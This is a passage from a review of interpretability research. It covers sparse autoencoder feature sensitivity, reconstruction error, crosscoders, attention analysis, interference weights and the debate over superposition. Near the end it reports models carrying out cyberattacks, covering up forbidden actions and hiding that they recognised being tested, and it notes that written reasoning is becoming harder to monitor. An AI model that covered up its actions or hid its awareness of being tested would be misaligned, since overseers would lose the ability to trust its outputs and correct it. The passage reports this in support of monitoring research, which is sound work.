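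The other three features were inactive on most of the relevant snippets. The brain-sciences feature, for example, didn't fire anywhere in a passage that Claude had rated 10, about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from regrowing. The tourist-attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

The showcased features were still more sensitive than most, ranking in the top 0.1% to 10% of all features. But in a dictionary of a million features, about a thousand are more sensitive than one at the 0.1% mark. The most sensitive feature for tourist attractions, labelled 1M/11480, responds to descriptions of their history. It fired on every snippet rated 9 or more but missed some with lower ratings. The most sensitive feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to experimental methods in studies of people, and the researchers couldn't interpret the one for transit. High sensitivity isn't enough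 by itself, because a feature that fired on every text would be perfectly sensitive but wouldn't distinguish one text from another.

The researchers considered two explanations. One is that several features share the concept. They found another feature that fires close to the word "brain", often where the showcased feature is inactive. Among the 50 features that responded to the most snippets, different sets of features responded to different groups of snippets. If so, the label "brain sciences" was too broad for the showcased feature, which was only one of several that represent the concept.

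The other explanation is that the dictionary lacks some of the necessary features, perhaps because they are dark matter. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they couldn't find a combination of interpretable features that accounted for every clear instance of a concept. But neuroscience isn't a rare subject, so if the features are missing because they are rare, they must be for narrower topics within it, such as the regrowth of nerve fibres.

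Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem of overly broad labels by not describing features in words. They gave language models texts that activate a feature and had them write similar ones. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to fire on the new texts, even though human reviewers confirmed that these resembled the originals. So bad labels can't be the whole explanation for low sensitivity.

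Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, across seven types of SAE. Larger dictionaries may contain rarer concepts, but a typical entry in them is a less reliable sign of whether its concept is present.

### The part that an SAE fails to rebuild

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean reconstruction error, the difference between an activation vector and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Anyone with the model and the SAE can calculate this error, whereas Olah uses the term for features that may or may not exist.

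The two would amount to the same thing if missing features caused all of the error. The size of the error doesn't rule this out. As a rough calculation, suppose that a model has 1.2 billion equally strong features, that an SAE has found the 12 million most common, and that the *n*th most common is 1/*n* times as common as the first (Zipf's law). The missing features would then account for about a fifth of the variance, although each one's share would be negligible. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

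Engels and colleagues instead examined what kind of error it was by testing how well linear functions of the original activation vector could predict it. They used publicly available SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They reported that the linear functions predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size, except in the first and last few layers, where the functions did worse. For the full error vector, which also includes direction, the figure was 15% to 72%.

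Errors from missing features should be easy to predict linearly from the activation vector. If an SAE has no entry for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others, the resulting error is just the part of the activation vector that lies along that direction, and a linear map can extract it. Once a larger dictionary includes the feature, this part of the error disappears. A linear map can't reproduce errors that come from the SAE's own nonlinear steps, such as when interference activates the wrong entry.

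In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, wider dictionaries reduced only the linearly predictable part of the error. With the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes. Rare features are therefore probably not the whole problem, because if they were, wider dictionaries should steadily reduce all of the error. In some other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

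Engels and colleagues also tried a stronger algorithm for choosing which entries to activate. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Leaving out the nonlinear part damages the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it is not harmless noise.

This is good evidence that wider dictionaries alone won't eliminate the reconstruction error, but it doesn't show that the nonlinear part of the error contains no missing features. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were only about five percentage points less interpretable. The argument from linear prediction also works best when the missing features have their own directions. If a billion of them share a few thousand dimensions with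 the features already found, no linear map can separate the two groups cleanly, and some of the missing features would end up in the nonlinear part.

Unexplained variance can also be misleading. Many language models produce a few enormous values at certain tokens, which can put nearly all the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan found that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately scores very well, even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

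Delisle and Tan trained an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.89% of the variance lay along a single direction. The SAE missed 33% of the remaining 0.11%, which is only about 0.04% of the total variance. Its dictionary had just four times as many entries as the vector has dimensions, so a larger one would probably do better. When they removed the dominant direction before training and restored it afterwards, the unexplained share of the remainder fell by about a third, to roughly 22%. In the other models they tested, the same change reduced it by less than 5%.

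The variance figure published for Claude 3 Sonnet could have the same flaw if that model has a dominant direction. Rescaling every vector by a common factor, as Templeton and colleagues did, wouldn't remove the flaw. It has little effect on the figures for the SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied, where the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction is typically only 2% to 5% higher, in relative terms, than the unexplained share overall.

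## The five hurdles and what became of them

After missing features, Olah listed four more problems in "The Next Five Hurdles":

- Cross-layer superposition: a network may spread one feature over neurons in several layers.
- Attention superposition: it may also spread one attention job over several attention heads, the units that move information between tokens.
- Interference weights: some connections between features serve no purpose and exist only because the features share dimensions.
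- Zooming out: a list of millions of features and connections is not yet an understanding of the whole network.

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah wrote that a year earlier superposition would have been first on the list of hurdles and attention superposition a distant third. SAEs had changed the order. Olah was optimistic about the new list, partly because few people had worked on these problems and partly because researchers could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had often held up all the work that depended on solving it.

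### Features spread over several layers

An SAE reads the activation vectors of a single layer. But every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a feature that appears in layer 5 is usually still there in layer 10, and separate SAEs on those layers would both find it. Two neurons in different layers can also build a feature jointly, because a later layer receives only the sum of their outputs, which is the same whether or not the neurons are in the same layer.

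In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and others on the Anthropic team proposed the crosscoder, an SAE that reads and rebuilds many layers at once. Each dictionary entry has one strength per token, as before, but a separate direction for each layer:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ *e*ᵢˡ · *x*ˡ + *b*ᵢ), *x̂*ˡ = *c*ˡ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢˡ

Here *l* runs over the layers. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reconstructed activation vectors more accurately than separate SAEs with the same total number of dictionary entries, which suggests the separate dictionaries contained many duplicates. But the crosscoder took more computing power to train.

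A crosscoder identifies which features are present but not how the model computes one from another. The team's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) addressed this by introducing the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If the model strengthens the same feature in five successive layers, the transcoder can represent this with one feature instead of five. The researchers could use the transcoder to draw a graph for a given prompt, showing which features activated which others on the way to the output.

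When the best transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. The graphs therefore include error terms, which restore what the transcoder missed but don't explain it. Merging five steps into one could also mislead, because the model may really perform all five. The method makes cross-layer features much easier to study, but a tidy graph doesn't prove that the model computes its answer that way.

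### Pivot tables and attention

The 2025 graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they showed that information had moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head had attended to the source token.

The pivot-table note of July 2024 deals with the simplest case of this problem, a model with one layer of attention and no MLP. The 2021 paper had shown that such a model can work through skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens with a gap. When the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier, for example, a head can look back at "keep" and make "mind" more likely. Two matrices describe everything a head does of this kind. Leaving out the normalisation steps, they are

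*C*_QK = *W*_Eᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *W*_E, *C*_OV = *W*_U *W*_O *W*_V *W*_E

*W*_E turns tokens into vectors. *W*_Q and *W*_K produce a query for the current token and a key for the earlier one, and their dot product is the attention score. The QK matrix entry for "in" and "keep" therefore measures how strongly "in" attends to "keep". *W*_V and *W*_O determine what the head writes after attending to a token, and *W*_U converts that output into a score for every possible next token. The OV matrix entry for "mind" and "keep" measures how much attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind".

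Both matrices have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so nobody can read them whole. A pivot table shows only the highest-ranking key tokens, each with the queries that attend to it and the outputs it promotes. Turner and the other contributors ranked each key *k* by

*H*(*k*) = max over *q* of (*C*_QK[*q*, *k*] × *P*[*q*]) × max over *o* of *C*_OV[*o*, *k*] × *P*[*k*]

where *P* is how often a token occurs in the training text. The 2021 version included the frequency of the key but not that of the query.

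Suppose two keys are equally common and have equally strong effects on the output. The first gets an attention score of 10 from a query that makes up one token in a million, and the second gets a score of 4 from a query that makes up one token in a hundred. The old formula ranks the first key higher. The new one multiplies each score by the query's frequency, giving 0.00001 and 0.04, so the second key ranks higher by a factor of 4,000. That makes sense because training puts very little pressure on the model to handle the rare query correctly, and its high score may be an accident. The contributors found that the new formula improved the results only slightly.

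They wrote the note because the original result was unexpectedly hard to reproduce, and small details of training made a large difference. In their best runs, about 25% to 75% of the entries were interpretable skip-trigrams, along with many entries in which the head just copied a token. They recommended suspicion if the share of interpretable entries was below about 10%, since a researcher may then be "interpreting" patterns that aren't there. These figures come from models with one to four layers. The tables also leave out token positions, so they can't show a head that always attends to the previous word.

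A more basic limit is that a pivot table describes one head. If several heads share a job, each table shows only a fragment of it, possibly mixed with fragments of other jobs. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is a product of two vectors, each of which is roughly a sum of features. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of features:

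score ≈ Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢ*g*ⱼ (*d*ᵢᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *d*ⱼ)

where *f*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the feature strengths at the current and earlier tokens. This is much like the QK matrix of a pivot table, but with features in place of tokens, and it works in a large model. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, the researchers traced attention to the right option partly to a "correct answer" feature there. They could also measure how much each head contributed to a connection in the graph.

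This explains attention on one prompt at a time but doesn't split the heads into single-purpose parts, and there is still no general method for doing so. Even in the next study's four-head model, the researchers thought the heads probably had mixed roles.

### Connections that serve no purpose

Suppose that one feature, "this text is in French", writes the vector (1, 0) to the residual stream, and that a later feature, "this line of code has a bug", reads the stream along (0.3, 0.95). The dot product, 0.3, is the virtual weight between the two features, so French text always raises the bug detector's input slightly. This connection is a side effect of superposition and isn't useful to the computation. It does no harm if the detector's threshold is high enough. But a researcher who looks only at the weights will see a link from French to buggy code and may try to explain it.

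The pentagon from the toy model of superposition has the same problem. Its five features have 25 virtual weights between inputs and outputs. The five that connect a feature to itself do what the network was trained to do, and the other 20 are interference. In 2025, Anthropic researchers returned to this toy model and found that a weight's effect on the loss predicts whether it is interference. They also found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens, but they had no direct evidence that these were interference weights.

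In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such evidence in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. They used a transcoder to split its MLP into 4,096 features, then multiplied out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of original parameters.

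One of these weights connects the token "IN" to the output "utions". When the model is completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE and has reached "IN", this is the largest weight on the direct path from that token to the output. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are plain tokens, so the weight can't be the result of a badly extracted feature.

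The researchers scored the weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight that adds the amounts *a* to the scores of the possible next tokens, it is

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_*p*(*a*)

where the variance is taken over the model's own output probabilities *p*. If a weight adds 2 to the score of a token with a probability of 30%, the formula gives 0.42. If the token has a probability of 0.01%, it gives only 0.0002. That is why "utions" can have a large weight and hardly matter: other parts of the model have already made it very unlikely. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size also moved "E", the correct next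 token, up to second place.

Weight size alone was an unreliable guide. The largest weights were helpful and easy to understand for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but they were associated with Arabic script for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words.

A feature that fires on newlines in blocks of code was more puzzling, because its largest weights didn't explain its behavior. Its largest positive weights came from token positions, but an opposite contribution through attention almost cancelled them. Its weight from the newline token itself was weak. The most effective weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from firing on spaces and tabs. Attention signals that the text is the right kind of code.

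The most effective weights in the model were overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six families of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness can't separate them completely.

Turner, Wu and Batson had hoped that removing the interference would leave a model sparse enough to read. They removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

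| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

The model's loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training, so removing most of its virtual weights increases the loss by relatively little. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million is still about 50 million weights, which is a lot for a one-layer model. When the researchers kept only 1%, which is close to the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

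A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Most of these help very little, and the researchers estimated that keeping 2.4% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million weights, and preserving 99% would require keeping 13.6%. These estimates assume that the effect of removing many weights equals the sum of the effects of removing each one, which may not be true.

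The researchers concluded that the main obstacle is the choice of units. A model might look dense when described token by token but sparse when described in terms such as languages and parts of speech. Reading a network from its weights therefore requires more than identifying interference. It's also unclear how much of this applies to large models. Helpfulness took a lot of computation to measure even in this tiny model, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training might have changed the balance between useful and harmful weights.

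### From parts to the whole

*Circuit Tracing* avoided interference weights by studying one prompt at a time, since a connection between two features doesn't matter on a prompt where one of them is inactive. As a result, each graph explains only a single output. The researchers also had to group related features by hand to make the graphs readable, and in a companion paper they reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody has yet combined such graphs into an account of a whole model.

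The difficulty of giving such an account is one reason for the Anthropic team's turn towards safety work, which Lindsey, in the update of 3 December 2026, expects to pay off either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also points to changes in the models themselves:

- Developers rely on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, and this may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect activations directly could fill the gap.
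- Models have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what was going on inside the model at the time.

Some of the new tools work without an inventory of the model's parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped auditors find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a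 primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Neither decision proves that a full account is impossible, but two of the leading teams now think other work is a better use of their time. Olah had pictured five hurdles followed by the final task of understanding the network.

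### The dispute over superposition

Olah's list took superposition for granted. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early evidence for it, now thinks that they misread that evidence.

Part of the case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Cammarata also compared versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had broader neurons, such as a single one for all kinds of car. Under superposition, one would instead expect smaller networks to have more neurons that mix unrelated things, because they have less room.

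For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative activations of a neuron, taken separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures may have developed step by step. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job. A generous reader could find a chain of associations between almost any two topics, so these estimates need tests that don't rely on such judgements.

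*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, supplies some. It argues that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do and predict when they fire. To test sparsity, the researchers kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its MLP blocks on any token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by just 2.9%.

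Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier work mostly asked what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, although its activations alone would suggest mixed meanings. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one meaning, since the John neuron still fires in unrelated contexts. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to it.

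Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks. Using neurons to detect harmful text, without any extra training, generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. It repeats Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still well above the roughly 8% that Goodfire reported for its one model. But the number of neurons needed for each token rises about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

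The test doesn't examine what individual neurons mean, so it doesn't contradict the finding that they are readable. But it shows that readable neurons wouldn't make a large model easy to read, since explaining one prediction might involve a great many of them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that interpretability was supposed to help explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not be enough for that.

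If Goodfire is right, missing features become a less pressing problem, because researchers can start from a model's existing neurons. Interference weights would remain a problem. The connection from "IN" to "utions", for example, links the two tokens directly, without passing through a neuron or a dictionary feature, and arises because 4,096 tokens must share 256 dimensions.
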